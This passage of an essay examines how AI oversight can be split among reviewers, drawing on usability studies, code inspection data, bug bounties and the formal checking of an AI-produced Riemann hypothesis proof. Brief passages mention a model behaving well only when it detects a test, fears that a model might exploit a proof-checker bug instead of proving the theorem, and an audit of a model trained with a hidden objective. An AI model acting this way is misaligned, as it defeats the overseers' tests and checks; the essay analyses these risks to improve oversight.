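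Collins tested the idea on himself, after following research on gravitational waves for more than thirty years. He and a physicist in the field wrote answers to the same questions. Nine other researchers then compared the answers without knowing who had written which. Seven could not tell, and two thought Collins was the physicist. This is good evidence that someone can learn to talk like a specialist without being one, but weaker evidence that such a person could spot a danger the specialists had missed, because the test did not require Collins to do that.

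An integrator also doesn't need thirty years of expertise in every field. They could have recognised the danger in the 737 MAX without being able to write flight software, but they would have needed to know that MCAS now worked at low speeds, that one sensor could activate it, that a fault in this sensor would cause other warnings, and that the safety analysis assumed that the pilots would respond promptly.

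For an AI model, the integrator would similarly have to know what each finding assumes, to notice when someone applies the result of a test done without internet access to a model that has it. The integrator also has to judge how far to trust each specialist and notice questions that nobody has been assigned. A list of findings won't help much in noticing those questions, because it covers only what someone has investigated.

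### Why several people cannot easily share the job

Integrators can share some of this work. Suppose, again for illustration, that a system has 21 parts, and that it takes ten hours to learn enough about one part to see how it might affect the others. One person would need 210 hours to learn about all of them. If every danger involved only two parts, 21 people could divide the work by learning about five parts each. If the parts were assigned in a pattern that mathematicians call a projective plane, exactly one person would know both parts in each of the 210 possible pairs. The group would finish learning in 50 hours instead of 210, although together they would spend 1,050 hours.

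This arrangement works much less well if a danger involves more parts. There are 1,330 possible sets of three parts, and somebody knows all three in only 210 of them, or 16%. If each person still knows only five parts, the company would need at least 133 people to cover every set of three and at least 1,197 to cover every set of four. The sensor, software, cockpit and pilots of the 737 MAX are a set of four.

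In practice, people can do better than this by talking to each other. Someone who knows two of the parts involved may suspect a problem and ask a colleague about the third. But if no one suspects a problem, the crucial fact has to come up by chance, and the hidden-profile experiments give reason to doubt that it will.

One person who knows all 21 parts could in principle notice any of these dangers. They would still miss some, since nobody can go through 5,985 sets of four one by one, and working memory limits how many things a person can relate at once. A second person who learned the whole system independently might notice something the first had missed. This would make the judgement more reliable, but each would still need the full 210 hours.

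The integrators can start before the specialists finish. They can attend the specialists' meetings, learn what each test assumes and suggest further tests. If they have learned about most of the parts by the time the last result arrives, they may need only a few more days. But if that result contradicts an assumption behind earlier findings, they have to reconsider everything that depended on the assumption, and they can't begin until the result arrives.

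## How many more flaws does each extra reviewer find?

People who search for flaws don't have to wait for one another, although an integrator may have to wait for other people's results. Fifty people can probe the same AI model on the same morning, and a flaw that one of them reports is worth knowing about even if the other 49 find nothing. The case for dividing oversight is therefore strongest for searching. The fiftieth person's value to a company depends on how often that person notices something everybody else missed.

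### The formula for independent reviewers

Suppose that each reviewer has a probability p of finding any given flaw, and so misses it with probability 1 − p. If the reviewers work independently, two of them both miss it with probability (1 − p)², and all n of them miss it with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. On average, the share of flaws that at least one person finds is

share found = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

Nielsen and Landauer (1993), in *A Mathematical Model of the Finding of Usability Problems*, fitted this formula to eleven studies of problems that make software hard to use. In some studies, experimenters watched people use a program, and in others, evaluators inspected it and listed its problems. The formula fitted most of the results closely. The value of p ranged from 0.12 to 0.58, with an average of 0.31. At that average, five people find about 84% of the problems. If p is 0.05, five people find 23%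 and fifty find 92%.

The nth reviewer adds p(1 − p)ⁿ⁻¹ to the share of flaws found. At p = 0.31, the first reviewer finds 31% of the flaws and the tenth adds about 1%. At p = 0.05, the first finds 5% and the tenth adds about 3%. There is therefore more reason to hire a tenth reviewer when each one finds few of the flaws, as long as the flaws are serious enough to justify the cost. For a medium-sized software project, Nielsen and Landauer estimated that up to 16 evaluations would be worth paying for, although the benefit per dollar was highest at four.

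An average p can overstate how many flaws a small team will find. MeasuringU's *Will Five Users Really Find 85% Of All Usability Problems?* points out that five users find about 85% of the problems that affect at least 31% of users, and fewer of the rest. If half of a system's flaws have a p of 0.57 and the other half a p of 0.05, the average is still 0.31, but five people find only 61% of the flaws, and nearly all the flaws they miss have a p of 0.05. In one of Nielsen and Landauer's studies, 15 people tested a package of office programs and ran into 145 problems. Just one person ran into each of 76 of these problems, so a sixteenth person would probably have found more.

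### When reviewers have the same blind spot

Reviewers are independent only if one person's missing a flaw makes the next person no more or less likely to find it. People with the same training often miss the same things. Security engineers might test an AI model for weeks without noticing that it encourages delusions, which a psychiatrist might notice in the first conversation. If a model behaves well whenever it detects a test, everyone whose tests it detects will miss the same flaws.

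If a share b of the flaws is invisible to everyone of a certain kind, n reviewers of that kind find

share found = (1 − b)(1 − (1 − p)ⁿ)

where p is now the chance of finding a flaw that they are able to see. When a fifth of the flaws are invisible, no number of such reviewers can find more than 80%.

| Reviewers | p = 0.31, no blind spot | p = 0.05, no blind spot | p = 0.31, a fifth of flaws invisible |
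|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 31% | 5% | 25% |
| 2 | 52% | 10% | 42% |
| 5 | 84% | 23% | 67% |
| 10 | 98% | 40% | 78% |
| 50 | over 99% | 92% | 80% |

Suppose the company could also hire a different kind of specialist, who finds 31% of the flaws in the invisible fifth and no others. This specialist adds 6.2 percentage points to the share of flaws found, regardless of how many of the original reviewers the company already has. A fourth reviewer of the original kind adds 8.1 points and is still the better hire. A fifth adds only 5.6, and an eleventh adds 0.6, about a tenth of what the specialist would add.

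Nielsen and Landauer's data include such a case, in which three groups separately evaluated a telephone banking system with 16 known problems. The average p was 0.21 for evaluators without usability training, 0.38 for usability specialists and 0.58 for specialists who also knew about telephone interfaces. The curve that best fits the untrained group levels off at 12 problems, while the curves for both groups of specialists reach 16. This suggests that adding more untrained evaluators would still have left about a quarter of the problems unfound, although the formula also slightly underestimated the total in most of the other studies. Nielsen (2000) recommended testing three or four people from each group when a product has several distinct groups of users.

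### Why four inspectors found no more than two

*An Experiment to Assess the Cost-Benefits of Code Inspections* (Porter, Siy and colleagues, 1997) randomly varied the number of reviewers on a real project. Developers at Lucent Technologies divided the code of a new compiler into units of about 300 lines and carried out 88 inspections over 18 months. Each team had one, two or four reviewers, drawn at random from a pool of 11 experienced developers. Some units went to two teams. The reviewers first read the code separately, then met with its author to agree on a list of defects.

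Teams of two found more defects than single reviewers, but teams of four found no more than teams of two. This is puzzling, because two reviewers hardly ever found the same defect while reading, and reviewers in the larger teams did just as well individually as those in the smaller teams. Four people should therefore have found about twice as many defects as two.

The difference seems to have arisen in the meetings, where teams of four rejected a larger share of the issues that reviewers had raised. Porter and colleagues suspect that some of the rejected issues were real defects. Chance may also explain part of the difference, since only 13 inspections had a single team of four, and a typical unit yielded only about four defects. The experiment therefore doesn't refute the formula, but it suggests that a group can reject real defects that its extra members find. Reviewers of an AI model could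 reduce this risk by trying to reproduce each reported flaw instead of debating whether it is real.

Somebody has to check the reported issues, and there can be many of them. Only 13% of the issues that Lucent's reviewers raised while reading were true defects. About half required no change, and most of the rest concerned style. If fifty people reviewing AI raised ten issues each and the same share were true defects, they would report about 65 real flaws and 435 other issues. Different people can check different reports at the same time, so the checking adds person-hours but not necessarily much elapsed time.

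Team size had no effect on how long the inspections took. The median time from the request for an inspection to the end of the meeting was about ten working days, most likely because developers had other work and full calendars. One arrangement took 20 days because a team of two inspected the code and its author repaired the defects before a second team of two began. Only four inspections were done this way, but the arrangement is a clear example of a serial step. It did not clearly increase the number of defects found.

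### How many reviewers software projects use

Most companies have since replaced formal inspections with quicker reviews of small changes. Rigby and Bird, in *Convergent Software Peer Review Practices* (2013), compared such reviews at Microsoft, the chip maker AMD and two Google-led projects. Although the projects differed greatly, the median review involved two people besides the author. Authors at Microsoft typically invited three or four. Reviews with more active participants had only slightly more comments and led to no more revisions of the code.

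Two reviewers is the number busy companies settle on, which may not be the number that would find the most flaws. The projects kept no reliable count of defects, so Rigby and Bird had to use comments and revisions instead. The median change at AMD was only 44 lines long, and two people may be enough to review 44 lines but not an AI model. Authors and reviewers also brought in more people when a change seemed risky.

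Who reviews a change may matter more than how many people review it. *Peer Review on Open-Source Software Projects* found that reviewers on these projects are experts who concentrate on changes in their own area. *Group versus Individual Review Requests* (2026) examined over 66,000 revisions of the Firefox browser. When developers asked a group for a review instead of a particular person, the reviews were of higher quality and took about as long, possibly because someone who knew the code, or had time to read it properly, could volunteer.

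Reviews also do more than find flaws. *The End of Code Review* (2026) cites a study by Czerwonka and colleagues at Microsoft, who concluded that reviews there seldom catch deep errors of logic and are mainly valuable for spreading knowledge and keeping code easy to maintain. Rigby and Bird estimated that reviewing at least doubled the number of files the median developer at Microsoft had seen. Seeing a file is much less than understanding it, but an extra reviewer who finds nothing may still be better prepared for the next review.

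### How much can each person read carefully?

So far we have treated p as fixed, but it falls when people have too much to read. Lucent's developers generally inspected no more than 300 lines in a session of at most two hours, or about 150 lines an hour if they used the full two hours. In a survey of people who write research software, *Peer Code Review in Research Software Development* (2025), 84% said they spent at most five hours a week on review. At Lucent's pace, five hours is enough for 750 lines. Even so, 29% of respondents said they usually review large or very large changes.

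*Does Order Matter?* (2026) covers 330,000 pull requests (sets of proposed changes) from 182 projects. Each additional file in a pull request lowered the odds that reviewers commented on any given file by about 8.7%, so ten additional files would lower them by about 60%. Files later in the list also had more bugs that reviewers missed and developers had to fix afterwards. Some of this may be due to differences between the files, since their order wasn't random. But if reviewers do tire as they go down the list, reviewers who all start at the top will tend to miss the same flaws, and a company could make them more independent by having them start in different places.

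Another option could be to give each reviewer less to read. Suppose that ten people each read everything but have to skim, so each has a 5% chance of finding any given flaw. Together they find about 40% of the flaws. If each instead reads a different tenth of the material carefully enough to find half of its flaws, together they find 50%. Dividing the material works only for flaws that lie within one part, so the better arrangement depends on how dangerous flaws that span several parts would be.

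Recent data suggest that reviewers are increasingly skimming. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined open-source projects for AI research and development, with 54,000 to 162,000 accepted pull requests per quarter. From early 2024 to mid-2026, the median regular contributor's code output rose by 183%, while human reviewers' comments per thousand lines fell to 46% of the earlier rate for pull requests without signs of AI use and to 36% for those with them. Taken together, these figures roughly suggest that reviewers are writing about as many comments as before, spread over almost three times as much code. The lower rate could also mean that the code has fewer faults, but it is at least consistent with reviewers paying less attention.

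Hiring more reviewers would help when the problem is throughput. *The Final Bottleneck*, a programmer's essay of February 2026, describes a project with more than 2,500 pull requests waiting, some now too old to use. It also describes a project that automatically closes pull requests from contributors who aren't already trusted, which is a small-scale form of pacing. Monperrus, a software researcher, argues that neither more reviewers nor pacing would let people keep up with machines, and that overloaded reviewers end up approving whatever they receive. He would have AI check the work of AI. That could clear the queue, but people would understand even less of what they approve.

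### Fresh searchers

Companies can also bring in outsiders through a bug bounty programme, which pays anyone who reports a new security flaw in the company's systems. Maillart, Zhao and colleagues (2016), in *Given Enough Eyeballs, All Bugs Are Shallow?*, studied 35 such programmes on the website HackerOne. The number of flaws found grew as the number of participants to the power 1.10, so a programme with twice as many people found about 2.1 times as many flaws.

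Under the formula for independent reviewers, doubling the number of people can at most double the number of flaws found. Maillart and colleagues suggest that each participant sets off a cascade of discoveries and attracts other people. A simpler explanation is that large, well-known systems have more flaws and also attract more searchers. If so, adding people to a given programme would help less than the exponent implies. The data also leave out how long people searched, so we can't use them to work out how much an extra hour of work finds.

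The results for individuals are more useful for deciding whom to hire. Within one programme, each person's discoveries declined quickly. On the fitted curve, a tenth find was a little over 1% as common as a first. Across all programmes it was about 9% as common, because people who ran out of ideas on one system moved to another. Maillart and colleagues conclude that searchers complement one another, because each has particular skills and habits of thought and finds the flaws that suit them. Ten people who search for a week may therefore find flaws that one person would not find in ten weeks.

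Maillart and colleagues therefore advise companies to focus on recruiting people who have never taken part, rather than on keeping those who have done well. They criticise Uber for using its programme to find a few talented people to hire. This advice need not conflict with Naur's view that a program dies when its team disperses. Naur was concerned with comprehension, which takes years to build, whereas a searcher may benefit from not knowing how the developers expect people to use the system. A company could keep a permanent team to understand its models and regularly replace the people who attack them. Brooks's law would be less of a problem for the attackers, since they can start without learning what everyone else has done.

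Even as newcomers joined, the rate at which a programme found flaws fell roughly as time to the power −0.4, so ten weeks after the start it was about 40% of what it had been after one week. Most discoveries in a typical programme came soon after its launch. If searches of AI models follow the same pattern, a 14-day waiting period with many searchers could reveal a large share of the flaws that such people can find. Later finds required higher rewards. New programmes also drew people away from older ones, so companies that release models at the same time may have to compete for the same searchers.

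### Are many eyes enough?

The title of Maillart's paper comes from Eric Raymond, an advocate of open-source software, who wrote that "given enough eyeballs, all bugs are shallow". Raymond named this Linus's law, after Linus Torvalds, the creator of Linux. He meant that if enough people test and develop a program, almost every problem will be obvious to somebody.

Andrew Meneely and Laurie Williams tested the idea in 2009 on the kernel, or core, of a version of Linux. Meneely's *Investigating the Relationship between Developer Collaboration and Software Security* (2011) describes an updated version of the study, covering 10,454 files that developers had changed in the 16 months before release. Of the files that at least nine developers had changed, 44.4% turned out to have a security vulnerability, compared with 2.9% of the others. In Linux, the programming language PHP and the network tool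 Wireshark, files that six or more developers had changed were at least four times as likely to be vulnerable as other files.

Meneely compares this to having too many cooks in a kitchen. But he counted the people who changed a file, and people who change code can introduce flaws as well as find them. The vulnerable Linux files had also been changed more than three times as often on average, perhaps because their code did more difficult or more important work. And Meneely could count only the vulnerabilities that somebody had found. If more people do find more flaws, the files that more people look at should have more known vulnerabilities, even if they are no worse than the rest.

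A later study by Meneely and colleagues came closer to testing the effect of reviewers. It covered 159,254 reviews of code for Chromium, the browser on which Google Chrome is based, and 667 vulnerabilities that those reviews had missed, according to *Publications*, a list of Meneely's work at the Rochester Institute of Technology. Files with more reviewers were again more likely to be vulnerable, even after the researchers allowed for file size. Developers may have asked more people to review code that seemed risky. But files were less likely to be vulnerable if their reviewers had worked on fixing earlier vulnerabilities. This agrees with the banking example, in which people who knew what to look for found flaws that others kept missing.

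The n in the formula also includes only people who actually look for flaws. In 2014, researchers revealed Heartbleed, a flaw in the free encryption software OpenSSL that had let attackers read private data from a server's memory for about two years. Anybody could have read the code, but thousands of companies could each assume that somebody else had checked it. Only two people maintained OpenSSL, although 66% of websites relied on technology built around it, according to *Are All Bugs Shallow?*, a blog post by the security company Mend.

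Someone using the name Jia Tan spent more than two years gaining the trust of the maintainer of xz, a widely used compression tool, and then hid a backdoor in it that could have given an attacker control of many Linux computers. Andres Freund, an engineer at Microsoft, discovered the backdoor in 2024 because logging in to a computer took about half a second longer than it should have. He knew how the system normally behaved and investigated the delay, although he was not reviewing xz. An AI developer that gives thousands of outsiders permission to examine a model should ask how many of them will do so, and whether any of them know the model well enough to notice something odd.

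### How many flaws are left?

A search produces a list of flaws, but people who decide whether to release a model also want to know what is missing from the list. Ecologists have a similar problem when they count the fish in a lake. They catch some, mark them, put them back and later catch some more. If half of the second catch has marks, the first catch was probably about half of all the fish. Reviewers can apply the same method, known as capture-recapture, to flaws. If one reviewer finds a flaws, another finds c, and m flaws are on both lists, then

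estimated total = a × c / m

If one reviewer lists ten flaws, a second lists eight, and four are on both lists, the estimated total is 20. Together the reviewers have found 14 different flaws, so about six remain.

The estimate depends on the same assumption of independence as the formula for finding flaws. If the system also contains ten flaws that neither reviewer can see, the lists and the estimate stay the same, but 16 flaws remain instead of six. If some flaws are much easier to find than others, both reviewers will tend to list the easy ones, and the estimate will again be too low. Porter and colleagues tried capture-recapture at Lucent and had to give it up, partly because reviewers often found no defects in common, in which case m is zero and the formula gives no answer.

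Nielsen and Landauer estimated the total number of problems by fitting their curve to the results of the first few people. With four people, the estimates typically varied by about 21% of the number of problems observed in the whole study, and with ten, by about 5%. But a steady estimate can still be wrong, as the banking example shows. Someone who had only the untrained evaluators' results could have fitted a good curve, concluded that the system had 12 problems, and never learned of the other four.

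A developer can test its reviewers more directly by planting flaws, as Anthropic did when it trained a model with a hidden objective and asked several teams to find it. If reviewers find eight of ten planted flaws, they may have found about 80% of the real ones too, as long as the real ones are no harder to find. The developer can't be sure they aren't harder, because it can plant only the kinds of flaws it has thought of. Similarly, if a hundred security engineers attack a model for a month and find nothing new in the last week, the developer has good reason to believe that few flaws remain that security engineers could find with those methods in that time.

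## What does mathematics show about checking a result without understanding it?

Mathematicians can sometimes be sure that a proof has no flaws even if nobody has read it, whereas people can't be sure of this about an AI model, however long they search. In most fields, people who check a piece of work thoroughly also come to understand much of it, so it is hard to tell how much their confidence depends on that understanding. But in mathematics, a proof can be checked thoroughly without anyone understanding it.

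In *On Proof and Progress in Mathematics* (1994), the geometer William Thurston argued that mathematicians should ask how they advance human understanding of mathematics, rather than how they prove theorems. One of his examples was the four-colour theorem, which says that four colours are enough to colour any flat map so that neighbouring countries differ. Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved it in 1976 with a computer that worked through far more cases than a person could. Thurston thought the proof was controversial because people wanted to know why four colours are enough, and they could not learn this from a long list of cases. He thought the controversy had little to do with doubts about whether the proof was right.

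Thurston also noticed that an expert can explain an idea to another expert in the same field in minutes, while a lecture on it takes an hour and a paper takes readers hours or days. In conversation they can draw, gesture and skip whatever the other person already knows. The laser builders Collins studied likewise learned far more from visits than from articles.

### Twelve referees and the Kepler conjecture

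In 1611 Johannes Kepler conjectured that no arrangement of equal spheres is denser than the one greengrocers use for oranges, which fills about 74% of the space. Thomas Hales announced a proof in 1998, part of which he did with his student Samuel Ferguson. The proof consisted of about 250 pages of text and three gigabytes of computer programs and data.

The *Annals of Mathematics* gave Thomas Hales's proof of the Kepler conjecture to a panel of twelve referees, who ran a seminar on it and worked for about four years. They tested many separate claims, some of which took weeks, and found each one correct. In 2003 the head of the panel, Gábor Fejes Tóth, reported that the referees were 99% certain that the proof was correct. The journal published it even though they could not certify it. Its editor, Robert MacPherson, had told Hales that they never would, because they had run out of energy.

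The referees were good at checking individual claims, but a single wrong step can invalidate a whole proof. If one step in a 10,000-step proof is wrong, referees who check 2,000 steps at random have a one-in-five chance of finding the error.

Hales decided to settle the matter with a formal proof. An ordinary proof skips steps that an expert can fill in. A formal proof includes every step, and there are so many that people generally leave the checking to a computer program called a proof assistant (Hales, 2026, *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*). Hales launched the project in 2003, expecting it to take about 20 person-years, and it finished in August 2014. The paper reporting it has 22 authors. Some worked on the written argument, some on a long classification of possible arrangements, and others on hundreds of inequalities that needed heavy computation. They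 used two proof assistants that could not read each other's proofs, so people had to transfer a result from one to the other and make sure it meant the same thing in both.

Dividing the work therefore gave mathematicians the certainty that the referees could not, but it took eleven years. Much of that time went into rewriting the argument so that a computer could check it.

### How strangers can prove a theorem together

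A later project went much faster. In November 2023 Timothy Gowers, Ben Green, Freddie Manners and Terence Tao proved the polynomial Freiman–Ruzsa conjecture for strings of zeros and ones. They showed that if adding every member of a set of such strings to every other produces a set at most K times as large as the original, then 2K¹² copies of a very regular set, itself no larger than the original, can cover the original. Tao then organised volunteers to formalise the proof in Lean, a proof assistant, and about two dozen people finished in about three weeks.

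They worked from a "blueprint", which divided the proof into small lemmas and charted which lemmas depended on which. A volunteer could pick any lemma that somebody had already stated exactly in Lean. Lean also lets people leave a lemma's proof blank and use the lemma anyway, so one person could use lemma seven to prove lemma eight while somebody else was still proving lemma seven.

Tao's volunteers knew the statement of every lemma in advance, so they could prove the lemmas in any order, even though the logical chain was as long as ever. People trying to discover an explanation can't work this way, because they don't yet know what the later ideas are.

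The volunteers also had little to tell one another, because they needed only the statement of a lemma to use it, so κ in Gunther's formula would be close to zero. They did not have to trust one another either. Lean rejects an invalid proof whoever submits it, so Tao could accept a stranger's proof without reading it.

Later work lowered the exponent in the theorem from 12 to 11. The formalisers could change the number, see which steps now failed in Lean, and repair only those. Reviewers who move from one AI model to the next have no such way to tell which of their old conclusions still hold.

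However, somebody had to understand the whole proof before anyone could divide it. Four mathematicians had already found the proof and written it up, and Tao and others had broken it into lemmas. So the three weeks were spent checking an argument that people already understood.

### The Riemann hypothesis

In 2026, mathematicians faced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that people did not understand. The hypothesis, which dates from 1859, is about how prime numbers are distributed. Aaronson (2026), in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*, explains it roughly in terms of chance. If each whole number x had a probability of 1/ln(x) of being prime, independently of the others, we could expect a certain number of primes up to n. The hypothesis says that the actual number differs from this by not much more than the square root of n.

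Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, used the company's model Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis and a more general version of it, and released the proof on 20 November 2026. The proof consisted of 175,187 files of Lean code, with about 17 million lines (Rubinstein, 2026, *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*). That is probably more Lean code than people have ever written (Williams, 2026, *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*). Alpöge did not publish a version in ordinary language. He first said that it would run to over 250,000 pages, but later called that figure a joke. The real length is about 60,000 pages (Landymore, 2026, *Human Mathematicians Can’t Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*).

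One person would need about 59 years of full-time work to read Alpöge's proof at the pace of Lucent's code inspections, about 150 lines an hour. A hundred people sharing the reading could finish in about seven months.

Mathematicians normally take months to check an important proof (Yates, 2026, *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*), but checking the proof of the Riemann hypothesis took a day. On 21 November, the maintainers of Lean and its main mathematics library, Mathlib, certified that the proof was correct. *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Lean and Mathlib communities, 2026) describes how they applied four tests that Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, had set out nine days earlier.

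The first test was whether the formal statement matches what mathematicians mean by the Riemann hypothesis. The second was whether the code compiles, meaning that Lean can process all of it without errors. Dozens of people ran it and got the same result. The third was whether the code proves the right statement, since a file somewhere in the 17 million lines might have redefined a key term and made the theorem trivial. To check this, the community wrote a separate file containing only Mathlib's version of the statement, and two independent programs confirmed that Alpöge's code proved exactly that statement.

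The last test was for mistakes in Lean itself. Breitner (2026) explains in *Riemann con leche* that Lean's developers recommend using several checking programs written by different people, because a bug in one is unlikely to be in the others. This became more urgent in 2026, when AI models got very good at finding such bugs. Some people worried that a model might exploit a bug instead of writing the proof it had been asked for, although Breitner had not seen one do so unless told to. The proof passed every checker. Two of the checkers have themselves been mathematically proven never to accept a false proof, provided that set theory is sound, and human reviewers who share a blind spot have no comparable guarantee.

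People organised this work, but computers did the reading. Outsiders may also need a company's help to run such checks. When Anthropic asked Buzzard to look at its 13 million lines of Lean for Fermat's Last Theorem, his computer ran out of memory. He told the company he could say nothing about the code until he had seen it compile, and Anthropic lent him a machine with 96 processor cores.

On 25 November Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, again with Claude, posted two versions of the Riemann proof, one of about 76,000 lines and a more readable one of about 300,000. The shorter version passed all of Rubinstein's checks the next day. One person could read it in about three months at Lucent's pace. At the end of November, McBurnett (2026) wrote in *After the heroes* that no human had read the original proof all the way through.

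### What people still had to read

People had to read the short formal statement to check that it meant what mathematicians mean by the Riemann hypothesis, because the computers could not. The zeta function takes a complex number s and gives another. In Mathlib's statement, if the function's value at s is zero, and s is neither 1 nor a negative even number, then the real part of s is ½. The statement relies on Mathlib's definitions of complex numbers and of the zeta function, which experts had also examined.

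People wrote this statement before Alpöge's proof existed, so nobody could have adjusted it to suit the proof. They wrote it as part of a project described in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (2025).

Even a short statement can contain a mistake. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), the post in which Buzzard proposed the four tests, gives a version of Fermat's Last Theorem that looks right but is false in Lean: aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ when a, b and c are natural numbers and n is at least 3. But Lean counts zero as a natural number, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. This mistake is harmless because Lean won't accept a proof of a false statement. A mistake that made the statement trivially true would be worse, because a proof of it would pass easily.

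A proof can also be valid but prove something other than the intended theorem. In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers, many of them with Lean code. Buzzard found that for around 38 of the 290 theorems with code, the code did not state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI had never said that it did, but a reader who heard only that Lean had checked the paper could easily have misunderstood what the check covered.

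Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen found a related problem in OpenAI's work on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids. According to their account, as summarised in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026), the Lean proof did not correspond to the written one. People who read the written proof to understand the result would have been studying an argument that Lean had never checked. Overseers may have the same problem if they confirm that an AI model's answer is right and then rely on the model's explanation of how it got there.

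A longer statement gives people more to understand before they can trust the check. A formal statement of the Hodge conjecture, another famous problem, needed more than 10,000 lines of new code beyond Mathlib. The company Axiom formally proved the classification of finite simple groups, which lists the basic building blocks of finite symmetry. Its statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions in an AI-written library. Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have carefully checked the definitions of the most exotic groups. He thought the best evidence for the statement was that Axiom had proved it, presumably because a mistake in the list would probably have made the statement false.

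Some mathematicians therefore want to slow down. In *How to Formalize All of Mathematics*, Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues (2026) expect great benefits from a well-coordinated effort to formalise mathematics, but fear that doing it badly would cause lasting damage. They are deeply concerned by calls to formalise everything as quickly as possible.

### How long will it take to understand the proof?

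Mathematicians learned from certification that the Riemann hypothesis is true. A few days later, Buzzard said, "At the minute, we don't even know why the theorem is true" (quoted by McBurnett). Aaronson expects mathematicians will probably need years to reconstruct the ideas for themselves, because they "move only at biological speeds". Tao expects the "digestion process" to take some time, but notes that mathematicians can at least ask a human author (Tao 2026, *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*). Alpöge may not be able to answer every question, since by his own account Claude was far ahead of him near the end.

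People disagree about how much this matters. De Toffoli and Duede, in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, say that an argument must give people insight to count as a proof. Hales cares most about reliability, which a formal proof provides whether or not anyone understands it. For some purposes, reliability is enough. Yates points out that mathematicians had proved hundreds of results assuming the Riemann hypothesis. These results now hold without that assumption, and nobody has to understand Alpöge's proof to use them.

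Tao gave a reason to want more than a checked proof in *Mathematics in the Age of AI*, a lecture at the 2026 International Congress of Mathematicians that he published in August. He expects proofs to become abundant, and wants mathematicians to give less credit for being first and more for explaining, refereeing and publishing proofs. He thinks the most valuable step is finding a result "its right proof rather than its first proof". In a September post, Tao (2026) worried that a solution produced mostly by AI could make an open problem less useful as a source of further advances. Thurston saw something similar in the 1970s, without AI. He proved theorems about foliations, a topic in geometry, faster than others could absorb them, and people left the field because they thought he was finishing it off. In his next field he put more effort into explaining the background, and many others joined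 him.

Within ten days of the Riemann announcement, people had divided much of the work of understanding the proof. Sernau's group shortened it. Bartosz Naskręcki built an interactive map of it with links to the code. Rubinstein had three AI models draft a guide for the original hypothesis, which grew from 164 to 265 pages in a day, and later a 45-page outline of the shortened proof. Jimmie Adriazola also used AI to produce a 73-page account. Axiom extended the method to a wider family of problems, although its result still depends on three published theorems that Axiom has not formalised.

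The Lean proof has no gaps, but these accounts written for people are far from complete. Rubinstein's 265-page guide derives the Riemann hypothesis from one main inequality, but it reduces that inequality to thirteen further hypotheses and proves none of them outright. Adriazola's account also lists steps that it takes on trust.

It is too early to say whether dividing the work will shorten the years that Aaronson expects. Because AI did much of the drafting, we also can't tell how much the extra people contributed. Plus Maths' *Jack Thorne on the proof of the Riemann hypothesis* reports that hundreds of mathematicians came to hear Thorne talk about the proof in Cambridge on 1 December. A lecture spreads an explanation quickly, but only after somebody has found it.

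An earlier proof by Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster, about the equations of fluid flow, gives some idea of how that happens. AI contributed a great deal to the argument, and the two spent several weeks reworking it into an acceptable form. By the time it came out in September, Buckmaster understood it well enough to explain some key ideas to Tao (2026) over the phone.

Mathematicians also divided the search for errors. On the day of Alpöge's announcement, Ravi Vakil of Stanford posted Alessandro Masullo's 940-page proof of the same hypothesis, written without AI. Brian Conrad had been reading it for months. According to Torres, several people used AI models to find problems in it within about eight hours. A public project of about ninety people and their AI agents then translated it into Lean. By the end of November they had found 293 statements that were false as printed. They also showed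 that the whole argument depended on one step equivalent to the Riemann hypothesis, so Masullo had in effect assumed what he wanted to prove. The project reached a verdict in ten days, whereas Hales's twelve referees worked for four years without reaching one, but AI agents may have done much of the project's work.

### Nobody can state formally that an AI system is safe

A company could oversee an AI model in the same way if it could write "this system is safe" as a formal statement. Strangers could then divide the proof among themselves, computers could check it in a day, and nobody would need to understand the model. But nobody knows how to write such a statement. It would need an exact definition of harm and an exact description of the people, computers and institutions the model might affect.

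Researchers have formally proved much narrower claims. In *Reluplex* (2017), Katz and colleagues proved properties of small neural networks designed to help aircraft avoid collisions. One property was that the network would never advise that the way was clear in certain situations where another aircraft was approaching from straight ahead. Each network had only 300 artificial neurons, and engineers could describe the relevant situation with a few numbers, such as distance, speed and angle. A few numbers can't describe the situations in which people use a general AI model.

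*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes extending the approach to more capable systems. Developers would write a mathematical model of the world and a specification of what counts as safe, and a verifier would establish that the system meets the specification within that model. The proof would show that the system is safe only if the world behaves as modelled, so somebody would still have to judge whether the model had left out anything important. Boeing's safety analysis of the 737 MAX assumed that pilots would respond promptly to a fault. A proof based on that assumption could have been valid without showing that the real aircraft was safe.

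People also could not take comfort from a successful proof in the way Buzzard did with the finite simple groups. An error in a list of groups will probably make a theorem false, and so impossible to prove, but an error in a definition of safety may well make the definition easier to satisfy. If the definition omits a kind of harm, a system that causes that harm can still pass.

Companies can still state narrower criteria exactly, for example that a program must never let a model connect to the internet. Many people can split the work of checking them, and may be able to prove that some of them hold. But before anyone decides to release the model, somebody has to judge whether the criteria together cover the ways it could do harm. For the Riemann hypothesis, the corresponding task was to confirm that a short statement meant what mathematicians had meant by it since 1859.

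## Can a hard question be split among people who each see only a part?

Strangers could formalise a proof together because they could use one another's lemmas without knowing how anyone had proved them. Most systems don't have such clear boundaries. Herbert Simon's *The Architecture of Complexity* (1962) argues that a system has to be nearly decomposable for people to study its parts separately. This means that the components within each part interact strongly, while the parts interact only weakly with one another.

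Simon's example is a building with thick walls between the rooms and thin partitions that divide each room into cubicles. If some spots start warm and others cold, the cubicles in each room reach the same temperature within hours, but the rooms take days. Someone who wants to predict a cubicle's temperature over the next hour can ignore the other rooms. To predict it over the next week, they need only each other room's average temperature. A different person can therefore study each room and give the others only its average temperature. If all the walls were thin, there would be no good place to divide the work.

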